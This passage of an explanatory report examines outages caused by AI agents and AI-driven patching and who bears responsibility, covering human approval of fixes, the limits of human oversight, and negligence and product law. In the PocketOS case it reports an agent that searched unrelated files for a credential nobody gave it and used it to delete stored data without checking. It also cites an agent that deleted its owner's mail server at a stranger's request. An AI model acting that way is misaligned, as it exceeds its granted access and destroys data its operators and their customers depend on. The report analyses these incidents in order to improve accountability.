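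Crane blamed Cursor for safety limits that failed and Railway for a command that deleted a customer's data without asking for confirmation. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, helped recover the data from Railway's disaster backups. Railway said that a customer's AI agent had called an old command using a credential with full permissions, and that the command lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. Railway has since added the delay.

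At least four parties could have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept the credential out of the agent's reach, Railway could have limited what the credential allowed, and Cursor could have blocked a destructive command. Anthropic could have trained a model that stops and asks when it finds a credential nobody gave it. The car rental companies dealt only with PocketOS. Crane spent the weekend helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, so PocketOS answered to its customers before arguing with its suppliers.

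### US banks and the NSA, November 2026

The best-known outages of 2026 have a weaker connection to AI-generated fixes. On Monday 16 November, thousands of customers of large US banks reported trouble reaching their accounts or sending money. *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems. The bank called the incident isolated and ruled out a cyberattack. A spokesperson said other banks' customers had delays only when dealing with Chase.

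The next day, parts of NSA Net began to fail. Staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, use this internal network to exchange classified information. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency staggered its employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the system. The NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to work on PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who said the agency had been patching security flaws in PHP. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be working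 again by 20 November.

Politicians were linking the outages to AI by 17 November, and a fuller account appeared the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, summarises a Washington Sun report based on three sources for private conversations with members of Congress. In those conversations, Wall Street executives and the NSA reportedly said that AI models had found flaws in their systems and that the rush to fix the flaws had overwhelmed the systems. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had already said much the same in public. A spokesperson for Warner told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches caused both the NSA's outage and the banks'. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive,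 blamed the banking outages on "real-time AI cybersecurity patching" on 24 November.

Other accounts make weaker claims. Trump administration witnesses told a House committee that patching was a cause, but they did not say that AI had found the flaws, as Starks (2026) points out in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. Matishak reports that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw. Clayton testified that the outages were separate events associated with "maintenance and technical changes", while Representative James Walkinshaw told him they were no coincidence, since everyone was patching frantically. Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, which also had outages that week, deny that AI had anything to do with theirs.

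Some of these explanations are compatible. A patch can introduce a bug, so JPMorgan's "software bug" and the executives' "rushed fixes" may be the same thing. "Routine maintenance" could also include patching, although emergency patching is hardly routine. What happened at Bank of America is less clear. JPMorgan's spokesperson said other banks had been affected only through their dealings with Chase, but Forlini lists Bank of America among the banks that suffered outages. Moynihan's explanation for the industry's recent troubles may refer to his own bank, other banks or both.

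The weakest evidence came from Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, who said that "one guy in the tech industry" had told him AI was to blame (Tangermann, *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*, 2026). He also said that new technology was overwhelming very old computers (Slashdot, *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*, 2026), but that would be true of many upgrades that have nothing to do with AI.

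Congress was the main place where anyone had to answer questions. Clayton, Mullin and the FBI's deputy director took questions in public, but none of them ran the banks' systems. The people who ran those systems reportedly gave their explanation in private, and the banks' customers heard from spokespersons. Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to test the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December.

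### Who found the flaw and who wrote the patch

*AI can find a flaw without writing the patch for it.* A programmer at the software's maker may write the patch, and a bank's engineers may install it. If the bank's systems then fail, no AI-generated fix has failed, and the questions about approval and testing are the same as for any bad software update. AI could also have written the patch, decided which patches to install first or installed them itself. None of the officials or companies has said publicly that AI wrote the patches behind these outages. Moynihan's phrase comes closest, but it applies equally to patches for flaws that AI found and to patches that AI wrote or applied.

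AI may still have been a cause in a looser sense. If models had not found so many flaws, engineers would not have hurried to fix them. The number of patches has certainly grown. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed 1,413 flaws. The update a year earlier fixed about 170. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) adds that the previous record was September's update, with nearly 1,000 fixes, and that the October update alone contained more fixes than Microsoft issued in all of 2020. Microsoft credits language models with finding many of the flaws. Krebs writes that AI "presumably" produced many of the patches too, which is a reasonable guess.

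Operators have had to find people to install the patches. PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the bank assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other models had found.

Volume alone could produce more outages, even if each patch were as good as before. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 breaks something important, and that patches fail independently of one another. The chance that at least one of *n* patches breaks something is then

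P = 1 − 0.999^n

P is about 16% for 170 patches and about 76% for 1,413. Real figures would differ, because Microsoft bundles its fixes, no bank uses every product, and patches installed together can interfere with one another. But the calculation shows why a cluster of outages is poor evidence that AI writes bad patches. The same number of human-written patches could have caused a similar cluster, particularly with less time to test each one.

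Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, and that attackers can exploit a known flaw during the delay. He compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, blamed implementation, saying that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Both views can be right, since the patches may have been necessary and operators may have installed them badly.

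Of the 1,413 flaws fixed in the October update, attackers were already exploiting only one, and at least 78 were critical. An operator could in principle have installed the fixes for those flaws first and tested the rest at a normal pace. That would have been risky, because attackers also have AI tools and can study a published patch to work out the flaw it fixes.

### The argument that it was "user error, not AI error"

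Amazon's statement about the December interruption is the clearest version of a defence that other operators and suppliers are likely to use. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption, and that the fault lay in the permission, since a correctly configured role would have prevented it. It concludes that the error was the user's and not the AI's.

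Both premises are believable. Engineers broke live systems long before AI agents existed. In February 2017, an AWS engineer following a written procedure mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended, which disrupted Amazon's S3 storage service and the many websites that relied on it for about four hours. Although a person had made the mistake, Amazon's public account stressed that the tool had allowed the engineer to remove too much capacity too quickly, and Amazon changed the tool. Its account of the December 2025 incident instead stressed the missing limits on the user's access. The remedy was sensible both times, because a limit on access works whoever makes the mistake.

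Another merit of the "user error" argument is that it keeps responsibility with human beings. People have long used computers as scapegoats, and "the AI did it" would let the managers who granted the access off too easily. But "user error" suggests one careless person, and the user who started the agent may not have configured the role or decided that an agent should inherit an engineer's full access.

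The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. If the interruption required both an excessive permission and a decision to delete the environment, both were causes. The first premise is only that an engineer could make that choice, which is true even if an engineer would make it once in a career and the agent would make it every week. An engineer with the same permission might have considered deleting everything to fix a minor fault and decided against it, or might at least have asked a colleague.

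The difference is measurable in principle. Let *a* be the probability that the agent deletes the environment when it has this task and this permission, and let *h* be the same probability for an engineer. Assume that the agent would delete the environment in every case in which an engineer would. The share of the agent's deletions that would not have happened with an engineer in charge is then

1 − h/a

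If the agent and an engineer are equally likely to delete the environment, none of the risk comes from choosing the agent, and Amazon is right that the choice of tool made no difference. If the agent does it in 0.5% of tasks and engineers in 0.01%, choosing the agent accounts for 98% of the risk. The permission was equally faulty in both cases, so that fault doesn't show which case applies.

Published comparisons of people and AI tools offer support for both sides of the dispute. In the GuardedAct experiment, a hand-written runbook damaged healthy services almost as often as a model acting directly, which supports Amazon's position. In DBA-Bench, however, human administrators safely repaired far more databases than the best automated system, which supports the reply to Amazon. Neither experiment used Kiro or a task like the one in December.

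The PocketOS case supports the reply. The credential was much too powerful, and a person could have used it to delete the same volume. But when a password failed during routine work in a test environment, the agent searched unrelated files for a key and used it to delete storage without checking what was on it. A person would probably not have done that. An operator that relies on nobody noticing an old credential takes a bigger risk with an agent that can search every file in seconds.

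In the Amazon wiki case, by contrast, the AI tool supplied the judgement and the engineer acted on it, so "user error" is literally true. But it explains little unless the engineer had reason to doubt the advice.

### Evidence that would decide it

For the December interruption, a few records would go a long way.

| Evidence | Supports "user error" if | Supports the reply if |
|---|---|---|
| The task the engineer gave the agent | The engineer asked for the environment to be rebuilt | The engineer asked for a small repair |
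| The approval record | The engineer saw the deletion and agreed to it | The agent went ahead without showing it |
| The history of the role | People with this role had caused similar damage | People had used it for years without trouble |
| The alternatives open to the agent | Deletion was the standard remedy | A smaller, reversible repair was available |

The approval record matters most because it could show whether the agent displayed a clear warning and the engineer accepted it. If so, the choice was at least partly the engineer's. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It is still unclear whether anyone saw this particular deletion before it happened.

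A rerun would be stronger evidence than any single record. Amazon could rebuild the faulty environment as a test copy and give the same version of Kiro the same task and permission many times. It could then give the same task and permission to engineers who hadn't heard about the incident. Suppose the agent deleted the environment in 10 of 50 runs and none of 20 engineers did. At the usual 95% level, the engineers' result would still be compatible with a true deletion rate of nearly 14%. If none of 60 engineers deleted it, that upper limit would fall to about 5%, and it would be hard to dismiss the agent's choice as one anyone might have made.

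Even then, the test would measure only what happens once a person or agent has the task. Agents can attempt many more repairs than people, so an agent that is as careful as an engineer on each one may still cause more outages in a year. An operator would also need to compare failures per 1,000 changes for people and agents with similar access and similarly difficult work. Outsiders can't run either comparison, but Amazon could run both because it has the logs, the role's settings and the old versions of the tool.

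## Whether the engineer who approved the fix can fairly be held responsible

Even a complete record of what an AI tool did would not be enough to decide how much blame belongs to the person who approved its fix. Philosophers traditionally hold people responsible only if they had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, traces the matching excuses, compulsion and ignorance, back to Aristotle. Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A person can also be partly responsible.

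### What the engineer could do in 90 seconds

In the payments case, 90 seconds was long enough to read a short proposal to restart the database and allow more retries, and to check one or two graphs. If the proposal mentioned the overloaded database, the engineer could see the most important fact. Someone who runs payment systems should know that retries add requests, so the danger was foreseeable without knowing how the model works. But the engineer probably could not see how many payments were about to fail and retry at once.

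Testing the change was harder because a trial on a copy of the system under realistic traffic would usually take longer than 90 seconds, unless the operator had already built a simulation like GuardedAct's into the tool.

The engineer could have refused the fix, but if slow payments count as downtime, ten minutes of checking would have used almost half the monthly downtime allowed under the processor's uptime commitment. The engineer might also have approved the restart and rejected the retries, but only if the tool let people approve part of a proposal.

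The engineer could still have restored the old retry limit within moments after approving the change, so their control lasted well beyond the 90 seconds. Leaving the new limit in place for hours would be a worse failing than approving it if the engineer had seen requests double, but hardly a failing if the tool had reported success and no graph showed retries.

So the engineer bears some responsibility, but it is fairly narrow. Thompson advises describing an outcome specifically before looking for the person responsible. The bank's $3 million loss also depended on the database having no defence against a flood of retries. But approving extra retries for a database known to be overloaded was the engineer's own decision, and the engineer can fairly be asked to explain it.

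### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the more radical argument that nobody is responsible for the actions of a growing class of machines that learn.

Matthias argues that an operator who runs an ordinary machine according to its manual takes over control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from the behaviour described in the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement does not work for a machine that learns in use. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift has changed its own settings since delivery, and neither could the operator. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either of them.

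A human supervisor does not close the responsibility gap if the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Requiring a pathologist to check every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. The payments processor has a similar problem because it asks an engineer to check the conclusion of a tool that can read logs faster than its engineers can.

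The gap is narrower for AI-generated fixes than for the lift. The model inside a repair tool normally stays the same between incidents. The changes at the operator's end are mostly to text, such as runbooks and incident notes, which people can read and correct. But the model's output is still hard to predict, so part of the difficulty remains.

A better reply is that somebody can be held responsible for choosing to deploy an opaque tool. The manager who connected the tool to live payments could not have predicted this particular proposal, but could have predicted from the published repair tests that some proposals would be bad. Thompson argues that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

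Matthias anticipates some of this. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings, and that a society can knowingly accept a risky technology for its benefits. But he denies that a known failure rate settles responsibility for a particular error, and he thinks we cannot do without these machines. His case depends heavily on that last claim, because people are less to blame for a choice when they had no real alternative. The processor had several alternatives, such as keeping the tool read-only or capping the retry limit.

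This reply mostly shifts responsibility away from the engineer, who probably did not choose the tool. It also does not show that the manager chose badly, since deploying the tool may have been sensible if it shortens most outages. In that case, the manager owes an explanation but deserves little blame.

### The moral crumple zone

The engineer may well be blamed first, whether or not they deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology.

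One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe that helped start the accident.

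Elish's other main example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be considered to have failed.

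A repair tool with an Approve button fits this pattern closely. It displays a proposal, waits for the engineer to click and then does exactly what the engineer approved. By that standard it worked as designed, even if the proposal was terrible. In 2015, Tesla proposed a similar arrangement for its cars, in which drivers would confirm an automatic lane change by using the turn signal.

Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident and made it worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. A newspaper can still be unfair to someone who made a serious error. And blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and investigators blamed its manufacturer because the technicians could not have known that it was malfunctioning.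 Elish's examples show how blame can be misplaced, but not how often. Elish also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

This reply gives some reason to blame the payments engineer, who may have had accurate information that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. But, as with Amazon's "user error" defence, blaming only the engineer would leave out the managers who allowed the tool to raise the retry limit without a ceiling.

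### Many hands

When many people are involved, no single contribution stands out. Nissenbaum counts this among the obstacles to accountability, and Thompson (1980) had already named it "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. AI agents increase the number of contributors. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent deleted its owner's mail server because somebody else asked it to. The paper lists five candidates for blame, without choosing between them: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the company that trained the model.

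Thompson thinks that people give up on individual responsibility too easily. If the engineer could be excused because anyone else on call would have approved the same fix, then every engineer could be excused, and nobody would be responsible. "I had no choice" usually means that every option was unpleasant. Here the engineer still had a choice, although a hard one, between approving a risky change and leaving payments slow for longer.

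Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further, calling it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility disappears when people act together. Thompson is more cautious. Even after an investigator identifies everyone's mistakes, the harm may be far greater than those mistakes seem to justify. Five small oversights at the processor could add up to a $3 million loss.

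Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design before anything goes wrong. They must know the system well and be free from pressure to ignore its faults. These requirements can conflict, because the people who know the system best often have the closest ties to their colleagues. At the processor, a named person could be responsible for the rules on what the AI tool may change. If a near miss exposed the missing ceiling on retries and nobody added one, that person would clearly be answerable. Some regulators can also impose personal penalties on executives.

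A blameless review avoids punishing individuals, but investigators still need to know who decided what. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticises the US commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to assign individual blame. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign.

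### The ironies of automation

Automation can also make the approver worse at the job. Bainbridge (1983) observes in *Ironies of Automation*, a study of industrial control rooms, that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to handle rare and difficult failures with skills they seldom practise. An engineer who has approved AI-generated fixes for two years may have forgotten how to diagnose an overloaded database.

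Operators who take over suddenly also lack a sense of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, whereas the payments engineer had 90 seconds. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argues that if an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person asked to check those decisions has been given "an impossible task".

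Approving a fix is only partly comparable to monitoring a control room. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The approving engineer does not have to keep such a watch, because the tool raises the alarm and explains its proposed fix in plain English. The engineer may also be able to reject a bad fix without being able to devise a better one. But a convincing explanation can make a bad fix easier to approve.

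Operators can respond by giving people practice. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or training them on simulators. An operator of online services could have its engineers diagnose some incidents before they see the tool's answer. This would slow some repairs, mainly when the tool seemed to be working well. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, warn that the usual remedies, including training and procedures, can also make a problem worse. A longer approval checklist, for instance, leaves less of the 90 seconds for thinking. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reports that the ironies remained three decades after Bainbridge wrote, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

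### Experiments on people who rely on AI

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews studies of this bias and related problems. In a controlled experiment by Perry and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices stop checking automation that is usually right, and that training does not reliably correct this. People became more vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied.

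Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI system when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. An approver could apply this partial remedy by looking at the database graphs and writing down a likely cause before opening the proposal. This takes time, but it gives the approver an independent view to check the proposal against.

These experiments make it likely that approvers miss more than they think, but none measured how often an on-call engineer catches a bad repair. They studied programmers writing new code, who can take their time and are not choosing between two risks during an outage.

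There is a further reason to expect missed errors, which Ghanem expresses as a formula. Let *b* be the chance that the tool proposes a bad fix in a given incident, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all incidents, the chance that a bad fix gets through is

P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average. Cov, the covariance, is positive when incidents that are hard for the tool are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half of all incidents are easy, with *b* at 1% and *t* at 10%, and half are hard, with *b* at 9% and *t* at 70%. The averages are 5% and 40%, and their product is 2%. The true figure is 3.2%, because most bad fixes come in hard incidents, when the reviewer is also weakest. An operator that tested this reviewer on faults spread evenly over all incidents would expect the reviewer to catch 60% of bad fixes, but the reviewer would catch only 36%.

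A reviewer who reads the tool's diagnosis first may adopt its mistaken assumptions. A second AI model may not be a more independent reviewer, because models from different companies often learn from the same public code and make similar errors.

### How approval load changes the result

Approvers also miss more bad fixes when they have too much to review. Suppose an engineer can spend two hours of an eight-hour shift on approvals, and 5% of the tool's proposals are bad. Suppose also that the engineer catches 60% of bad fixes when each review lasts at least five minutes, but only 20% when each lasts 90 seconds. These rates are invented, and an operator would have to measure its own.

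| Arrangement | Reviews per shift | Minutes per review | Bad fixes caught | Bad fixes applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 proposals, all reviewed | 24 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 80 proposals, all reviewed | 80 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 80 proposals, 60 approved in advance as a class | 20 | 6 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

When proposals rise from 24 to 80, the number of bad fixes applied rises almost sevenfold, even though the engineer works just as hard. Reviewing all 80 for five minutes each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of the shift. It would be unfair to blame the engineer for the extra failures if the operator set both the volume and the staffing.

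In the last row, the operator lets the tool apply 60 routine fixes without individual review, and 1% of those are bad. The engineer has six minutes for each of the other 20, which include most of the bad fixes. Fewer bad fixes reach the live system, even though the engineer reviews only a quarter of the proposals. Under these assumptions, the arrangement is better as long as fewer than about 4.4% of the routine fixes are bad. The comparison counts every bad fix equally, so it would mislead an operator whose "routine" class included a few changes that could stop all payments.

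### What makes an approval real

An approval is real only if the approver could reasonably have refused. Ghanem argues that real authority requires information, competence and time. The approver also needs the power to refuse without being punished for it.

In the payments case, useful information would have included the exact change, the current database load, the largest number of requests the new setting could produce, and how to reverse the change. Competence means understanding the failing system, not just having permission to approve changes to it. An operator can give the engineer time to investigate by allowing a safer temporary measure, such as accepting fewer new payments.

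An engineer's power to refuse a fix depends partly on the tool's design. The engineer should be able to accept the restart and reject the retries, and the tool should not proceed just because nobody has answered. Penalties for refusing can be less obvious. If managers judge engineers on how quickly they end incidents, a careful refusal that adds ten minutes may hurt an engineer's record even when it prevents an outage.

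An operator can check whether its engineers actually review the proposals they approve. If an engineer has accepted 500 proposals in a row and 5% of proposals are bad, about 25 of them should have been refused. The operator can also plant proposals it knows are bad, as Ghanem recommends, and block the tool from carrying them out. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would make people distrust it. That distrust could lead engineers to reject good repairs, so an operator should count wrongful refusals as well as missed errors.

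### Approving each fix or a class of fixes

Instead of having an engineer approve each fix, an organisation can decide in advance what the tool may do alone. Ghanem calls this an "action envelope". An accountable person defines a class of actions and sets its limits, and the operator audits the results afterwards. Every action in the class must be reversible within a time that the organisation can tolerate. The tool must ask for approval to do anything else, or be unable to do it. Bainbridge similarly concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable.

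A person who approves a class of fixes in advance can more fairly be held responsible than an engineer who has 90 seconds to approve one, because that person better meets the two conditions of responsibility, knowledge and control. They can spend days defining the class, studying past incidents, running tests and consulting colleagues. However, one mistake in the definition can be repeated across hundreds of fixes. The person also cannot know the circumstances of each incident, whereas an engineer on call may know that a large customer is about to run its monthly payroll.

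Organisations seem to want both automatic blocks and human oversight. Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, a study from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. About 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical. Because the two figures use different cut-offs, they can't be compared directly. In separate interviews, practitioners said that companies using agents find it difficult to oversee every agent and decision.

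In the payments case, the retry limit was easy to restore, but raising it could stop payments within minutes, so reversibility alone would not have been a sufficient test. Sensible rules would have let the tool lower the limit on its own but barred it from raising the limit while the database was overloaded. An engineer who overrode that ban would have had a specific warning and therefore much less of an excuse.

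## Who must compensate those harmed under negligence and product law

The engineer in the payments case may owe only an explanation, but the outage cost other people money. Suppose a café lost $1,800 in card sales during the five hours. The bank's contract with the processor will determine most of what the bank can recover. The café has no contract with the processor, the AI supplier or the model developer, so it has to rely on tort, the branch of law that lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts. It could argue that a defendant was careless (negligence) or that a product was defective (product liability).

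### A negligence claim, step by step

In English and American law, a claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

*Duty* is a legal obligation to take care not to harm the claimant. A driver owes one to pedestrians, but it is much less clear that a payments processor owes one to a café it has never dealt with.

*Breach* means taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. The processor may have breached its duty by letting the tool raise the retry limit without a ceiling, or through the engineer's quick approval. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the café would sue the processor, and the engineer would rarely pay anything.

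This rule does not extend easily to the AI tool, because it makes an employer answer for a wrong that another person committed, and software is not a person. The café must therefore show that some person or company behind the tool was careless. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

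*Causation* requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the fix. Payments were already slow before the fix, so if the slowdown alone would have cost the café $300 in sales, the fix caused only the other $1,500 of its loss. The AI supplier might argue that the engineer's approval broke the causal link between its tool and the outage. Courts are usually reluctant to accept this argument when the defendant should have expected the later mistake, and a company that sells a tool with an Approve button should expect users to approve some bad fixes.

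*Loss* must be of a kind that the law compensates, which is where the café is likely to fail.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

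B < P × L

In the payments case, the processor could have taken the precaution of a staged rollout, applying the higher retry limit to a small share of payments and watching the database before extending the change. Suppose this costs $2,000 and removes a 0.2% chance of a $3 million loss. Then P × L is 0.002 × $3,000,000, or $6,000. The precaution costs less than that, so the processor was negligent to skip it. The result would change only if staging removed less than a 0.067% chance of the loss, about one in 1,500.

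Each of these figures is open to argument. B includes the cost of delay as well as the engineers' time. If staging keeps payments slow for another 15 minutes, at $300 a minute, B rises to $6,500 and the formula no longer requires staging.

P depends on what the processor knew. A 0.2% risk might be reasonable for an average fix, but raising the retry limit on a database already known to be overloaded is much more dangerous. At a 5% risk, P × L would be $150,000, which would justify even a long delay. The processor's own records of past fixes would be better evidence of P than published benchmarks.

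L should cover every foreseeable loss, including the café's, so $3 million is probably too low. Courts rarely have figures this precise, and a jury will usually consider what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is still useful for comparing precautions. A fixed limit on retries might cost $500 to configure and would slow nothing down, so omitting it is harder to defend than omitting a staged rollout.

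### Why purely financial loss is often unrecoverable

Even if the processor was plainly careless, the café will probably recover nothing, because negligence law in England and most US states generally does not compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. American lawyers call this the economic loss rule.

The English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973) illustrates the limit on recovery. Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for damage to the metal in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. The court awarded nothing for the £1,767 in profit the factory lost on four more batches that it could not start without electricity. The café's lost sales resemble the lost profit on those four batches.

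The usual justification is that one careless act can cost a huge number of people a little money each. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A payments outage fits this description closely. Businesses can also protect themselves to some extent by accepting cash, arranging a second payment provider or buying insurance.

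However, the financial-loss rule can discourage worthwhile precautions, as the Hand formula shows. Staging costs the processor $2,000 and removes a 0.2% chance of an outage, so it saves the processor money only if an outage would cost it more than $1 million. If the rule and the processor's contracts leave it paying $400,000, the expected saving is $800. A processor concerned only with its own costs would then skip a precaution worth $6,000 to everyone affected.

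There are exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow renovation had lost it business, because the work was meant to benefit that restaurant in particular. But in 2019 the same court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The café is more like those businesses. A large retailer for which the processor had built a dedicated system would have a better chance. French law has no general rule against recovering financial loss, so the same outage could lead to different results in London and Paris.

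The bank faces a related problem because American courts often hold two companies to their contract and refuse to let one sue the other in negligence for the same financial loss. A claimant can sometimes avoid this by relying on a duty independent of the contract, as Delta Air Lines has tried to do in its suit against the security company CrowdStrike.

The rule also affects what the public learns about an outage. If a court dismisses the café's claim at the start, the processor never has to hand over its approval records or the tool's logs. People outside the company may then never learn whether the fix was careless.

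### Product liability for software

Product liability developed because buyers could rarely prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In practice, product liability differs least from negligence in claims about design, where many American courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. As in negligence, this means comparing precautions and their costs.

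American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. They have often treated it as a service, particularly when a company writes it for one customer. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over an AI chatbot proceed against its developer, Character Technologies, but this was an early ruling in a case about a teenager's death.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would make AI developers liable for defective designs. The claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant would not need this proof if the design was unreasonable enough.

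A ceiling on retries is an obvious alternative design for the tool in the payments case. It would have cost little and prevented the overload while still letting the tool restart services. However, the financial-loss rule also applies to American product claims, so a café that only loses sales because of a defective repair tool usually can't recover damages, though someone injured by the tool can.

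### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although an insurer or a consumer body may bring a claim in their place. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Claimants can also recover financial losses that result from this harm, such as an injured person's lost wages, but purely financial loss does not give rise to a claim.

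The bank's claim for lost revenue therefore meets neither condition, because the bank is a company and lost revenue is not a covered loss. The café owner might meet the first condition as an individual trading in her own name, but her lost sales would still be a purely financial loss.

| Loss caused by a defective AI-generated fix | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The bank's lost revenue | No |
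| The café owner's lost sales | No |
| A shopper's late fee after a failed payment | No |
| A software company's deleted customer database | No |
| A family's destroyed photographs | Yes |
| A hospital patient's injury and lost wages | Yes |

The directive matters more to hospitals than to payment companies. If an AI tool repairs a hospital's prescription system by restoring an old table of doses, and a patient receives twice the right amount, the patient could claim against the AI supplier as the tool's manufacturer. The model developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The hospital only used the tool, so a claim against it would normally depend on negligence or medical law.

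An operator can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. For example, a company that uses an AI-written patch to change how its customers' heating controllers behave could be liable as a manufacturer for any resulting fires. A small repair that restores the intended behaviour probably would not make the company a manufacturer.

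#### Evidence and presumptions

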